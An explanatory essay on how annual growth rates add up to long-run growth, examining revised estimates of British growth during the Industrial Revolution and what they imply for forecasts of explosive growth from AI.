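# Short-run growth rates and sustained acceleration in economic growth: the British Industrial Revolution and forecasts of explosive growth from AI

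## How good and bad years add up to long-run growth

In most of the centuries for which historians have estimates, economic output grew little or not at all in the long run, although it could grow very quickly in single years and even decades. Britain broke out of that pattern around the eighteenth century, though historians dispute the date, and output per person in rich countries now grows by around 2 percent a year. Some forecasters now expect advanced artificial intelligence to raise growth again, to 30 percent a year. Both the past change and the predicted one raise the question of whether fast years must become common before long-run growth can rise permanently.

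Sustained acceleration is a rise in the long-run growth rate that lasts for decades and is not later reversed. Fast years could be a precondition for it in three senses. In the arithmetical sense, the long-run average cannot rise unless fast years become more common, because it is an average of yearly growth rates. In the causal sense, fast spells bring about the later acceleration, for example when a boom pays for machines or laboratories that make later growth faster. In the evidential sense, fast spells are a sign that an acceleration is coming, whether or not they help cause it, so their absence is some reason to doubt a forecast of acceleration. The arithmetical sense allows exact answers, while the other two depend on history.

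### Output, output per head and compound growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. Growth rates refer to GDP adjusted for inflation. GDP per head is GDP divided by population, and gross world product (GWP) is GDP for the whole world.

Historical work on growth mostly measures output per head, while forecasts about AI usually concern total output. Broadberry (2020) estimates in *Dating the Great Divergence* that British GDP per head grew 0.44 percent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, while the population grew 0.77 percent. Total output therefore grew about 1.2 percent a year, nearly three times as fast as output per head. The distinction hardly matters if total output grows 30 percent a year, because with a population growing 1 percent, output per head would still grow almost 29 percent.

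Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to the output reached the year before. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and one that grows at 30 percent doubles in less than three. A frontier economy is a country at the highest existing level of technology and income. It has no more advanced economy to copy, whereas a poor country can grow quickly for a long time by adopting what others have invented. Forecasters call growth "explosive" when it is about ten times today's frontier rate, usually 30 percent or more a year in gross world product (GWP).

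Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that increases in labor, capital and other measured inputs don't account for. Economists use it as a rough measure of technological progress. A level effect is a one-off rise in output, which lifts growth only while it is happening. For example, a country that opens its ports might become 20 percent richer over ten years and then return to its old growth rate. Trend growth is the growth rate after a statistical model has removed year-to-year fluctuations.

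### Growing years and shrinking years

The economic historians Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, give a simple way to get from single years to the long run, by which they mean fifty years or more. They sort the years of a period into those in which GDP per head rose and those in which it fell, and write:

long-run growth = (frequency of growing × growing rate) + (frequency of shrinking × shrinking rate)

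The frequency of growing is the share of years in which GDP per head rises, and the growing rate is the average growth rate in those years. The frequency of shrinking is the share of years in which GDP per head falls, and the shrinking rate, a negative number, is the average rate of change in those years. Multiplying each frequency by its rate gives the contributions of growing and shrinking to long-run growth. Since the two frequencies add up to one, only three of the four quantities can vary independently. The formula is an identity that holds for any series of annual figures, so it does not by itself explain growth.

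In a summary of their research, Broadberry and Wallis report that GDP per head in 18 European and New World countries rose in 88 percent of years between 1950 and 2008, by an average of 3.06 percent, and fell in the other 12 percent, by an average of 1.23 percent. Growing years therefore contributed 0.88 × 3.06, or about 2.7 percentage points, to annual growth, and shrinking years contributed 0.12 × −1.23, or about −0.15 percentage points. These add up to a long-run growth rate of 2.55 percent a year.

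The sum can rise because good years get faster, because they get more frequent, or because bad years get milder. An invented economy that at first goes nowhere shows each change separately, and then a mixture:

| Change | Frequency of growing | Growing rate | Shrinking rate | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 3.0% | −3.0% | 0.0% |
| Good years get faster | 50% | 4.0% | −3.0% | 0.5% |
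| Good years get more frequent | 60% | 3.0% | −3.0% | 0.6% |
| Bad years get milder | 50% | 3.0% | −2.0% | 0.5% |
| Good years get slower but more frequent, and bad years milder | 65% | 2.5% | −1.5% | 1.1% |

How often the economy shrinks has a large effect on long-run growth because each year that switches from shrinking to growing replaces a 3 percent fall with a 3 percent rise, a difference of six percentage points. The mixture at the bottom of the table is the one that matters historically. Broadberry and Wallis find that long-run growth has improved mainly because shrinking became rarer and milder, including in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, and that the growth rate in growing years has usually fallen at the same time. They do not deny that faster growth in those years helps.

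Less shrinking can raise long-run growth only as far as the average rate in growing years. If the 18 countries had turned every shrinking year after 1950 into an average growing year, their long-run growth would have risen from 2.55 to 3.06 percent a year. A country that shrinks in half of all years can gain a lot this way. Today's rich countries can gain little more, so growth of 10 or 30 percent a year would have to come from much faster growth in good years.

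Periods with high growing rates have typically had high shrinking rates too, according to Broadberry and Wallis, although Britain is an exception. Smaller swings alone do little for long-run growth, because the average stays the same if gains in good years fall by as much as losses in bad years. Long-run growth improved in rich countries because the losses fell by more than the gains did.

Broadberry and Wallis also use the identity to argue against the explanation that steady technological progress turned bad years into merely slow ones. If progress added the same amount to every year's growth, they argue, shrinking would become rarer and milder, but growing would become both more frequent and faster, and in the data the growing rate fell. This argument isn't quite right about the growing rate, which can fall even when every year improves. Suppose an economy alternates between −0.5 and 4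 percent growth, and one point is added to every year. It now alternates between 0.5 and 5 percent, and its growing rate has dropped from 4 to 2.75 because the former bad years now count as weak good ones. But an upward shift can never lower the contribution of growing, which here rises from 2 to 2.75. Broadberry and Wallis appeal to falls in both quantities, but only the fall in the contribution of growing, where it occurs, rules out a simple shift.

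The identity uses simple averages of annual growth rates, which overstate compound growth whenever the rates vary. An economy that alternates between +5 and −5 percent growth has a simple average of zero, but it shrinks by about an eighth of a percent a year because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975. The discrepancy is negligible for a modern rich country, but it may not be for a pre-industrial economy whose long-run growth was itself a fraction of a percent a year.

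### What an isolated burst adds

The calculations from here to the end of the bound below use invented growth paths and do not come from published work. Suppose output grows at 2 percent in every year of a century but one, and at 30 percent in the remaining year. The compound average for the century is about 2.25 percent. The economy ends the century about 27 percent larger than it would have been without the burst, but growth in the next century is back at 2 percent, so the burst raises the level of output without raising its long-run growth rate. If one year in every ten has 30 percent growth, the compound average is about 4.5 percent, and output multiplies about 82 times over the century, compared with 7 times at a steady 2 percent.

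A burst of growth raises long-run income only if later declines don't cancel it. A fall of about 23 percent cancels a rise of 30 percent, and economists call a decline that cancels earlier gains a growth reversal. Broadberry and Wallis (2017) noted in an earlier version of their paper that the order of good and bad years within a fixed period does not change the total, though people are better off if the good years come first. For the same reason, a century's average growth rate cannot show when growth accelerated, so finding the date requires comparing shorter periods.

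A single burst of growth matters far more when there is no growth in other years. If output is flat for 99 years and rises by 30 percent in the hundredth, growth averages 0.26 percent a year, all of it from the burst. Much of the argument about growth before the Industrial Revolution concerns similar bursts that lasted decades rather than a single year. Jack Goldstone, in *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021), describes growth in north-western Europe before 1800 as a few good decades followed by long stagnation. Broadberry, in a reply to an earlier draft with the same title, objects that Goldstone fails to distinguish between two patterns. In one, income per head falls back to where it started after the burst, while in the other it stays level until the next burst and so rises in steps. Goldstone had suggested that societies usually kept their gains. Broadberry replies that if this had been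 the norm, most of world history would show a rising trend instead of the stagnation we see.

So bursts can be enough for slow long-run growth if they recur and the economy keeps the gains. A 30 percent gain once a century averages about a quarter of a percent a year for as long as the bursts continue. To grow a few percent a year, an economy would need gains of that size every decade or so, which is too often to call them isolated bursts.

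### How common fast years have to be

The same reasoning gives an exact lower limit on the number of fast years. Suppose that over some period growth averages g percent a year, that no single year exceeds M percent, and that a year counts as fast if it exceeds t percent, where t is below g. Call the share of fast years p. The fast years contribute at most M each, and the others at most t each, so the average satisfies

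g ≤ p × M + (1 − p) × t

and rearranging gives

p ≥ (g − t) / (M − t).

If growth averages 10 percent a year and never exceeds 15 percent, the share of years with growth above 5 percent is at least (10 − 5)/(15 − 5), or one half. This also holds for compound averages, because the simple average is never below the compound one. If growth averages 30 percent and never exceeds 40 percent, at least two thirds of all years must have growth above 10 percent.

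The share of years that must have growth above 5 percent depends heavily on the maximum growth possible in a single year. If that maximum is 30 percent, an average of 10 percent requires only a fifth of years to exceed 5 percent. If output can double in a year, about one year in nineteen is enough. When the average is below the threshold, no years need to exceed it. An economy can go from stagnation to steady growth of 2 percent without a single year above 5 percent, and the Industrial Revolution eventually led to a rise of roughly that size.

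The bound requires fast years only during the period of fast average growth, not before it. An economy could in principle grow at 2 percent for a century and at 10 percent in every year from then on. In the arithmetical sense, then, fast years must become common as long-run growth rises to a high level, but they need not be common beforehand. Whether they are a precondition in the causal or evidential sense is a separate question.

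### Fast spells as causes and as signs

Economic models differ on whether growth stays faster after a fast spell. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) describes the two standard cases. In the neoclassical growth model, a lasting improvement in an economy's fundamentals, such as its policies, speeds up growth for a while, after which growth returns to its old rate. The exception is faster technological progress, which comes from outside the model and raises growth permanently. In endogenous growth models, where the economy's own activity generates progress, an improvement in fundamentals also raises growth permanently. In both cases, the improvement causes the faster growth. The fast spell itself is a cause of later growth only if something it produces, such as investment or research, contributes to that growth.

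Hausmann and his colleagues then looked for accelerations in data from the 1950s onward. They required GDP per head to grow by at least 3.5 percent a year over eight years, at least two percentage points faster than before, and to end up above its earlier peak. They found 83 accelerations and could follow 69 of them for the next ten years or so. Growth stayed at 2 percent or more in 37 cases, slowed to between zero and 2 percent in 16, and turned negative in 16. So growth stayed at 2 percent or more after only slightly over half of the accelerations, and even 2 percent is well below the 3.5 percent required during the acceleration itself. Accelerations that began with an external shock tended to fade, while economic reform predicted the ones that lasted. That difference makes it doubtful that fast growth itself causes the growth that follows.

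Some of the 83 accelerations may not have been continuous. Gootjes, de Haan and colleagues (2024), in *A New Approach for Identifying Growth Accelerations*, object that a test on period averages can mistake a few very good years scattered among poor ones for an acceleration, which is the single-burst problem again. Using a method that accounts for the volatility of each country's growth, they identify 134 accelerations in 110 countries between 1951 and 2023. Their World Bank working paper, *Identifying Growth Accelerations*, puts the average length of an acceleration at 13.4 years, which is long for a boom but short for a sustained acceleration. Jones and Olken observe in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth* that very poor countries regularly grow rapidly, so fast spells are not rare even among countries that stay poor.

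Recent growth predicts future growth poorly. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, compared countries' growth in one decade with their growth in the next and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.36. Growth in the first decade accounted for only 6 to 13 percent of the variation in the second. They estimate that a country that grows five percentage points faster than average in one decade will typically grow between one and two points faster than average in the next.

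Most of this evidence comes from countries that could grow by copying others, so it applies less well to a frontier economy. It also starts with fast spells and tracks what followed them. Most booms lead to little lasting growth, but a boom could still have preceded every sustained acceleration. Testing whether a boom is a precondition requires starting with accelerations that lasted and examining the years before them. Britain's was the earliest such acceleration.

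## When British growth accelerated, and by how much

### The take-off and its revision

The idea that British growth accelerated suddenly owes much to the American economist Walt Rostow. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he argued that an industrializing country goes through a "take-off", two or three decades in which investment roughly doubles as a share of national income and growth becomes normal. He dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole soon published estimates of national output that seemed to fit his account. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2003) recounts that they put the turning point at about 1785. By their estimates, output then began to grow faster than population, and output per head grew more than three times as fast as in the rest of the eighteenth century.

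The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered these figures in the 1980s. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, found that industry had grown about a third more slowly around 1800 than earlier estimates implied. Crafts lowered the estimate of growth for the whole economy in a 1985 book, and Crafts and Harley (1992), in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, restated their joint position. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, summarizes their estimates of GDP growth as 0.6 percent a year before 1780, 1.4 percent from 1780 to 1800 and 1.9 percent from 1800 to 1830.

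The revision is larger for output per head. Deane and Cole estimated that it rose 87 percent between 1760 and 1831, or about 0.9 percent a year. Wrigley calculates that Crafts's growth rates imply a rise of only 29 percent, or a little over a third of a percent a year. Neither side disputes the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century, so slower growth up to that point means a larger economy at the start. National output in 1760 must have been about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole supposed, and much of the growth they placed after 1760 must have happened earlier. Employment shares, which don't depend on GDP estimates, also suggest earlier growth. By 1800 only about 40 percent of England's male workers were in agriculture, against 65 to 80 percent in most of continental Europe.

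Part of the error came from prices. Deane and Cole started from incomes in current money for a few benchmark years and divided them by a price index to get real output. If the index falls too fast, or rises too slowly, real output appears to grow too quickly. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, says that their index was inappropriate and led them to overestimate growth in the early nineteenth century considerably. He replaces the old figures with ones that rest on newer estimates of output, capital and hours worked:

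| Period | GDP growth, % a year | Growth of output per hour worked | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.85 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 1.48 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.38 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.86 | 1.06 | 0.68 |

Estimates for 1800 to 1830 have changed the most. Studies from the early 1980s that relied on Deane and Cole put annual growth in those decades at 2.7 percent for GDP and 1.3 percent for TFP. Crafts now estimates 1.62 and 0.19 percent. In the revised figures, the fastest productivity growth of the century came after 1856, long after the period Rostow had in mind. Crafts acknowledges that the figures for hours are the weakest part of the table, and one alternative series would make output per hour fall between 1760 and 1800.

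### Why booming cotton barely moved the total

The other part of the error came from weights. In any year, the growth of total output is the sum of each sector's growth multiplied by its share of output the year before:

growth of total output = (share of sector 1 × growth of sector 1) + (share of sector 2 × growth of sector 2) + …

Cotton was the fastest-growing of the large industries. Pereira estimates that output of cotton goods grew 5.7 percent a year before 1792 and 8.5 percent afterwards. But it started small. Harley cites an estimate that cotton made up just under 2 percent of industrial output in 1783, excluding building, food and drink.

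Suppose cotton is 2 percent of industrial output and grows 8.5 percent a year, while every other industry grows 1 percent. Industry as a whole then grows 0.02 × 8.5 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.15 percent. That is 0.15 percentage points more than if cotton had also grown 1 percent. If industry is a third of the economy, cotton's faster growth adds only 0.05 points to GDP growth.

Small mistakes about cotton's weight can therefore change measured industrial growth substantially. For his 1955 index of industrial output, which historians used widely, Walther Hoffmann assumed that industries without records had grown as fast as the average of those with records. In effect, this raised the weights of cotton and iron from about 6 percent each to about 12. With the growth rates in the example, raising cotton's weight from 6 to 12 percent increases measured industrial growth from 1.45 to 1.9 percent a year.

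Cotton's share does not stay at 2 percent. The table continues the example for forty years, with each industry's growth rate held constant. The 4 percent fall in price is an invented figure.

| | Cotton's share of industrial output | Industrial growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2% | 1.15 |
| After 40 years, if relative prices stay the same | 26% | 3.0 |
| After 40 years, if cotton's relative price falls 4% a year | 6.5% | 1.5 |

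Industrial growth can accelerate just because a fast-growing sector has become large. How much it accelerates depends on prices. Cotton became cheaper as machines improved, which held down its share of the value of output even as the quantity grew rapidly. An index that keeps the prices or shares of an early year will therefore exaggerate later growth. Harley found this problem in Deane and Cole's textile index, which appears to use weights from 1801. By 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of the index but only about 40 percent of textile income.

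The steam engine at first had even less effect on overall economic growth. Crafts estimates that it added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830. An industry or a technology can thus grow very fast for decades without the whole economy growing very fast in any single year.

### Trend growth from 1270 to 1913

In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2016, later published as a journal article), Crafts and Mills used annual data for 1270 to 1913 to date the acceleration more precisely than period averages allow. The data cover England up to 1700, Great Britain from then until 1870, and the United Kingdom after that. For the years up to 1870, Crafts and Mills took as given the estimates of Broadberry and his colleagues, who built up GDP from the output of farms, industries and services.

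Annual growth data are noisy. The variance of annual growth was 35 to 250 times that of trend growth, depending on the series, which means its standard deviation was about 6 to 16 times as large. When Crafts and Mills first used a smoothing method that lets the trend drift gradually, they got standard errors of about 0.8 percentage points. These were larger than most of the changes they were looking for, and no difference in trend growth between periods was statistically significant at conventional levels.

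They preferred a segmented trend, which is a series of straight lines joined end to end. They plot the logarithm of GDP per head against time, so that the slope of each line is a growth rate, and the slope may change only at a few break dates. They allowed breaks at the start and end of the Black Death (1348 and 1352) and in 1663, 1707 and 1822. The results are:

| Period | Trend growth of GDP per head, % a year | 95% confidence interval |
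|---|---|---|
| Before 1663, excluding the Black Death | 0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03 | 0.97 to 1.09 |

The Black Death killed nearly half the population and raised GDP per head by about 36 percent, but left trend growth unchanged. It is a clear example of a level effect, and a rare one because the gain lasted for centuries.

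Crafts and Mills chose the break dates by eye, starting from Broadberry and his colleagues' account of the same data. They explain that computer methods for finding breaks were not designed for this kind of model and tend to assume that errors are unrelated from one year to the next, which is not true here. That defense is reasonable, but the confidence intervals treat the dates as if they were known beforehand. Choosing breaks by looking at the data and then testing for them in the same data overstates how certain the results are. The dates also depend on the method. Greasley, Madsen and Wohar (2013) allowed exactly two breaks in a series that ran to 2011 and placed them in 1582 and 1853, the first 81 years earlier than in Crafts and Mills and the second 31 years later. Crafts and Mills dismiss that exercise as superficial, and it was a side issue in the 2013 article.

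The years from 1663 to 1707 are the closest this record comes to a burst of fast growth before the Industrial Revolution. GDP per head rose about 45 percent in those 44 years, then took 115 years to rise another 36 percent. The burst probably isn't just a product of where Crafts and Mills set their period boundaries, because the smoothed trend is also most clearly positive between 1662 and 1688, though only by the loose standard of one standard error.

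Growth then slowed by two thirds, but the gains were not lost. The faster spell had a level effect, leaving GDP per head nearly 30 percent higher than if it had grown 0.27 percent a year from 1663 onward. The lasting change in growth was the rise in the trend rate from 0.03 to 0.27 percent a year, which was small but meant that income per head no longer stood still from one century to the next. Extrapolating the faster spell in 1707 would have overestimated trend growth for more than a century, since it did not return to that speed until the 1820s.

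Crafts and Mills got a different date for the last break, 1781, when they fitted the same kind of model to total GDP rather than GDP per head. Trend GDP growth rose from 0.60 percent a year (0.56 to 0.64) to 2.04 percent (2.00 to 2.08), and trend growth of industrial production rose from 0.67 to 2.66 percent. So Deane and Cole's date of 1785 holds up fairly well for total output. But population was growing so fast that output per head accelerated little until the 1820s. Even at its peak, GDP growth was modest by later standards, reaching 2.27 percent a year in 1857 in a version of the model with a curved trend.

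### Whether shocks became permanent

The segmented trend gives far narrower margins of error than the smoothed one because it assumes that the trend is fixed between breaks and that shocks fade. Suppose shocks move output by about 5 percent in a typical year. If each shock fades before the next year, only shocks in the first and last years affect the estimate of average growth over a century, and its standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If every shock is permanent, the shocks accumulate and the standard error is 0.5 points, about seven times as large. Statisticians call a series trend stationary if shocks fade and difference stationary if they are permanent.

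The same distinction determines whether a year of fast growth has a lasting effect on output. If the economy is trend-stationary, a year of 8 percent growth is mostly good luck or recovery, and weaker growth afterwards brings output back to the trend. If it is difference-stationary, the gain remains and later growth builds on it.

David Greasley and Les Oxley proposed using this difference to define the Industrial Revolution. It would count as a distinct epoch if shocks to output were permanent during it and temporary before and after. The idea has some appeal, since an invention permanently raises what an economy can produce, while a good harvest raises output only temporarily. *Structural change and unit root testing* (Greasley and Oxley, 1994) divided British industrial production between 1700 and 1913 into three phases and identified 1780 to 1851 as the Industrial Revolution. *Technological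 Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992* (Greasley and Oxley, 1996) found that shocks were highly persistent during the Industrial Revolution and less so in the twentieth century.

The usual test, which Greasley and Oxley (2010), in *Cliometrics and Time Series Econometrics*, describe, estimates an equation of this form:

change in output = a + b × time + c × last year's output + recent changes in output + error

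If c is negative, output that is above its trend tends to fall back, whereas if c is zero, output does not return to a trend and shocks are permanent. The test assumes that c is zero unless there is strong enough evidence against it. A short or noisy series may therefore look difference stationary because it contains too little information. An unrecognized break in the trend can have the same effect. When Crafts and Mills treated 1663 to 1913 as a single segment, the test showed no sign of a stable trend in GDP per head, but once they allowed for breaks in 1707 and 1822, it showed a stable trend in every segment.

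Crafts and Mills first replied to Greasley and Oxley in 1994. They argued that an industrial revolution is a large rise in trend growth, whether or not shocks are permanent. They also argued that Greasley and Oxley had tested for a return to a straight trend, when the trend was curved because industrial growth had sped up and later slowed. The newer data partly support both sides. With a straight trend, industrial production between 1782 and 1851 is the only series from the period for which Crafts and Mills could not reject permanent shocks (p = 0.22). With a curved trend over 1782 to 1913, they decisively rejected permanent shocks to industrial production.

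The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a flexible enough curve can follow almost any drifting series, and because the two tests cover different periods. But seventy years of data are too few to show that shocks were permanent, and Crafts and Mills found no similar change in GDP. The first reply seems right regardless, because a country could have permanent shocks and no growth if the good and bad ones canceled out.

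### Productivity estimates from wages and population

The estimates so far all depend on reconstructing output, which is harder for earlier periods. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) instead infer English productivity from wages and population, two of the better-recorded series. They find that productivity did not grow before 1600, grew about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew 5 percent a decade, or about half a percent a year, from 1810 to 1860.

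The earlier working paper, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), sets out the method, beginning with a simple economy that produces everything with labor and a fixed amount of land. If employers pay workers what an extra worker adds to output, then

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

where W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is land, L is labor and α measures how strongly land limits production. More workers on the same land means a lower wage. In logarithms, the wage equals a constant plus productivity minus α times labor, so anyone who knows α can calculate productivity from the other two.

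Bouscasse and his colleagues estimated α from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s to see how far wages rose in response, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. They got an α of 0.70, so if the population grew 10 percent and wages didn't fall, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

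Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved England's population, and wages rose. The population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost back to their 1300 levels, so productivity could not have grown much in between. After that, wages and population began to rise together.

The most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but it is uncertain. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1640 is 60 percent, and the probability that it began before 1680 is 73 percent. More elaborate versions favor 1600 more strongly. Bouscasse and colleagues assumed that the second acceleration began in 1810 and estimated only its size. Their method also assumes that wages matched what workers added to output. If employers' power to underpay had slowly weakened, the model would count the change as productivity growth, though they think any such bias is small.

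Bouscasse and his colleagues' estimate of how much productivity accelerated after 1810 depends almost entirely on how they treat land. Their simple model gives growth of 19 percent a decade. Adding capital lowers it to 16 percent, since some of the rise in wages came from better-equipped workers. The published figure of 5 percent comes from letting land become less important in production after 1760. Steam engines burned coal, so they needed less land than draft animals, human muscle and firewood, which all depended on fields or forests. Energy use in England and Wales grew almost elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of the increase was coal. They infer land's declining importance from rents, which rose only modestly while labor and capital multiplied. Rents should have risen far more if land had remained as essential as before. They estimate that land's weight in production fell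 from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

The lower figure follows because the population was growing rapidly while wages rose, and the less land limits production, the smaller the productivity gain needed to explain both. If α is 0.3 instead of 0.7, a 10 percent larger population at unchanged wages requires a productivity gain of 3 percent, not 7. Technology still contributed substantially, because the steam engine was largely responsible for the fall in land's importance. Bouscasse and his colleagues say that whether this fall counts as structural change or productivity growth depends on how detailed the model is.

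Land also affects whether productivity growth can raise wages for good. In the full model, higher wages make the population grow faster, and more people on the same land push wages down again. Steady productivity growth therefore takes wages to a higher level, where they stop. The logarithm of that level is

a constant + μ / (α × γ)

where μ is productivity growth per decade and γ is the response of population growth to wages. While land mattered as much as it did before industrialization, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold. With land's weight as low as it was by 1860, it would raise them about nineteenfold. So before coal, even a permanent increase in productivity growth would have had only a level effect on wages, although a slow one. Bouscasse and his colleagues estimate that population took more than a century to make up half of the losses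 from a plague, which leaves room for very long periods of rising or high income in an economy that still depended on land.

These results match the broad outline in Crafts and Mills of near-stagnation, then slow growth from some point in the seventeenth century, then an acceleration in the early nineteenth, but they do not show the burst after 1663. In the simple model, productivity grew 3.2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810. One possible reason for the difference is that GDP per head also rises when people work more, and in one recent series, days worked per worker increased through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

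Gradual growth from the seventeenth century could still have been a causal precondition for the later acceleration. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that earlier growth had made English wages high by the eighteenth century, and that high wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving machines. His argument depends on income having reached a high level by 1750, whether or not it rose in a burst.

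### The case that growth was faster or broader

Some historians think the gradualist figures miss much of what happened. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson criticized them in 1992. As Pereira summarizes the criticisms, the data are unreliable, the right sector weights are uncertain, and production outside factories is hard to estimate. National totals also hide large regional differences, and the sources mostly record adult men, which matters for industries such as textiles that employed many women and children. These problems make the estimates uncertain, but they do not show that better estimates would put growth higher. Crafts notes that a later reconstruction of GDP from the output side, by Broadberry and his colleagues, found slightly slower growth in the first three decades of the nineteenth century than he and Harley had.

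Economic historians also disagree about how many industries improved. Crafts and Harley held that cotton and iron were exceptional and that most of the economy changed little. Peter Temin objected that if only a couple of industries had improved, Britain should have exported their products and imported most other manufactures, yet it also exported paper, soap and woolen goods. Harley and Crafts answered with a computer model of the economy in which traditional industries exported more even though their productivity didn't grow, because a fast-growing population needed imported food and Britain had to export more goods to pay for it. The model shows that Temin's evidence doesn't settle the question, but it doesn't show that productivity in the traditional industries actually failed to grow.

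Pereira tested the claim industry by industry, using a statistical procedure to find the most likely break in each series. He found breaks between 1750 and 1800 in nearly all of them, and growth usually rose afterwards. Trend growth rose from 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year in linens and from 0.6 to 1.6 percent in woolen cloth. The evidence is weaker for paper, where growth rose only from 1.4 to 1.7 percent, and for sugar, where the 8.4 percent rate covers only the years from a break in 1797 to the end of the series in 1800.

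Even so, by the sector-share formula, broad and modest improvements could easily have added more to growth than cotton did. An acceleration of one percentage point across industries that make up half of industrial output adds 0.5 points to total industrial growth. Cotton's acceleration from 5.7 to 8.5 percent, at a weight of 2 percent, adds less than 0.06 points. Pereira's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth was confined to two industries, but a much weaker reason to raise the estimate of total growth. Crafts and Harley's index of industrial output already includes many of these industries, and Pereira finds that its growth rose only from 0.7 to 1.7 percent a year after 1773.

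The most persuasive objection is that output per head understates improvement in a country whose workforce was growing as fast as Britain's. Hours worked grew by roughly 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. If land had kept its pre-industrial weight of 0.54 and capital had kept pace with labor, that growth alone would have cut output per hour by about 0.7 percent a year. Output per hour rose 0.29 percent a year, so other factors must have contributed as much as one percentage point a year. The true figure is lower because land's importance was already falling, but the economy was clearly improving faster than output per head suggests.

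The disputed growth estimates fall within a fairly narrow range. Even the highest discussed here, by Deane and Cole, put growth in output per head at only about 0.9 percent a year between 1760 and 1831. That is roughly a third of the average that Broadberry and Wallis report for 18 European and New World countries between 1950 and 2008.

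## What British annual growth rates show

British GDP per head grew 0.15 percent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century, 0.43 percent in the second half, and 0.79 percent between 1800 and 1870. Either rise in the growth rate could have come from faster growth in good years, more frequent good years or milder bad years. Broadberry and Wallis attribute the first rise entirely to less shrinking, which is arithmetically correct. But the second rise was somewhat larger and came mainly from good years becoming more frequent. The sources for farm output before 1720 are also sparse, so there is some doubt about how much of the early shrinking was real.

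### How historians estimate GDP for every year since 1270

Governments did not measure GDP before the twentieth century, so Broadberry and his colleagues estimate it from the output of farms, industries and services. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) describes the procedure. For each crop, they multiply the acreage by the yield per acre. For livestock, they multiply the number of animals by the share that produced milk, meat or wool, and then by the yield per animal. The numbers come from the accounts of medieval manors, then from probate inventories, which list what a farmer owned at death, and from 1720 onward from farmers' own accounts.

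They estimate industrial output from surviving evidence of production, such as exports of woolen cloth, the number of blast furnaces in operation, taxes on tin and the number of book titles. After 1700 they rely mostly on Crafts and Harley's index. Services are harder to measure. They estimate commerce from the volume of goods sold, foreign trade, shipping and finance, and government from its revenue, but assume that housing and domestic service grew in line with population. To combine the three sectors, they start from a detailed table of the economy in 1841 and work backward, calculating each sector's share about every fifty years.

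Some of these series cannot show independent movements from year to year. The series for housing and domestic service fall only when the population falls. Leather and food processing, which are counted as industry, follow farm output, so an error in the harvest estimates also affects the industrial figures.

Estimating medieval farm output required further assumptions. Most surviving accounts describe the demesne, the land that a lord farmed directly. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) assumes that peasants grew the same mix of crops with the same yields, although one historian has put peasant yields about 11 percent higher and another thought they were lower. It also assumes that peasants kept a third fewer cattle than lords did on the same area of land, and that the total number of sheep did not change in the long run. The livestock figures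 are more speculative. But if assumptions like these are wrong, they mostly distort the level of medieval income and have less effect on its year-to-year changes.

Estimates of yearly changes are weakest for about 1550 to 1720, when they depend on probate inventories. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *British business cycles, 1270–1870* that each farm appears only once, after the farmer's death, and that there are often fewer than ten observations for a given year. As a rough calculation, suppose yields on individual farms typically differ from the national average by 30 percent. The average of nine farms is then typically off by 10 percent. Agriculture was about 27 percent of GDP in 1700, so estimated GDP is off by nearly 3 percent. Measured growth is off by nearly 4 percentage points, because it compares two years that each have their own error. Such errors produce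 a false rise followed by a false fall, or the reverse. They inflate the contributions of growing and shrinking about equally and leave long-run growth almost unchanged.

The period from 1451 to 1550 has the opposite problem. Direct evidence on farm output is so scarce that Broadberry and colleagues estimated it from prices and wages, which gave a much smoother series. To see how far the change of sources distorts the record, they compared fluctuations in GDP with fluctuations in farm prices relative to other prices, which are available on a more consistent basis throughout:

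| Period | Main evidence on farming | Average deviation of farm prices, % | Average deviation of GDP from trend, original series, % | The same after rescaling, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1271–1450 | Manorial accounts | 5.88 | 4.02 | 2.54 |
| 1451–1550 | Prices and wages | 5.77 | 2.19 | 2.49 |
| 1551–1720 | Probate inventories | 5.46 | 5.71 | 2.38 |
| 1721–1870 | Farm accounts | 4.51 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

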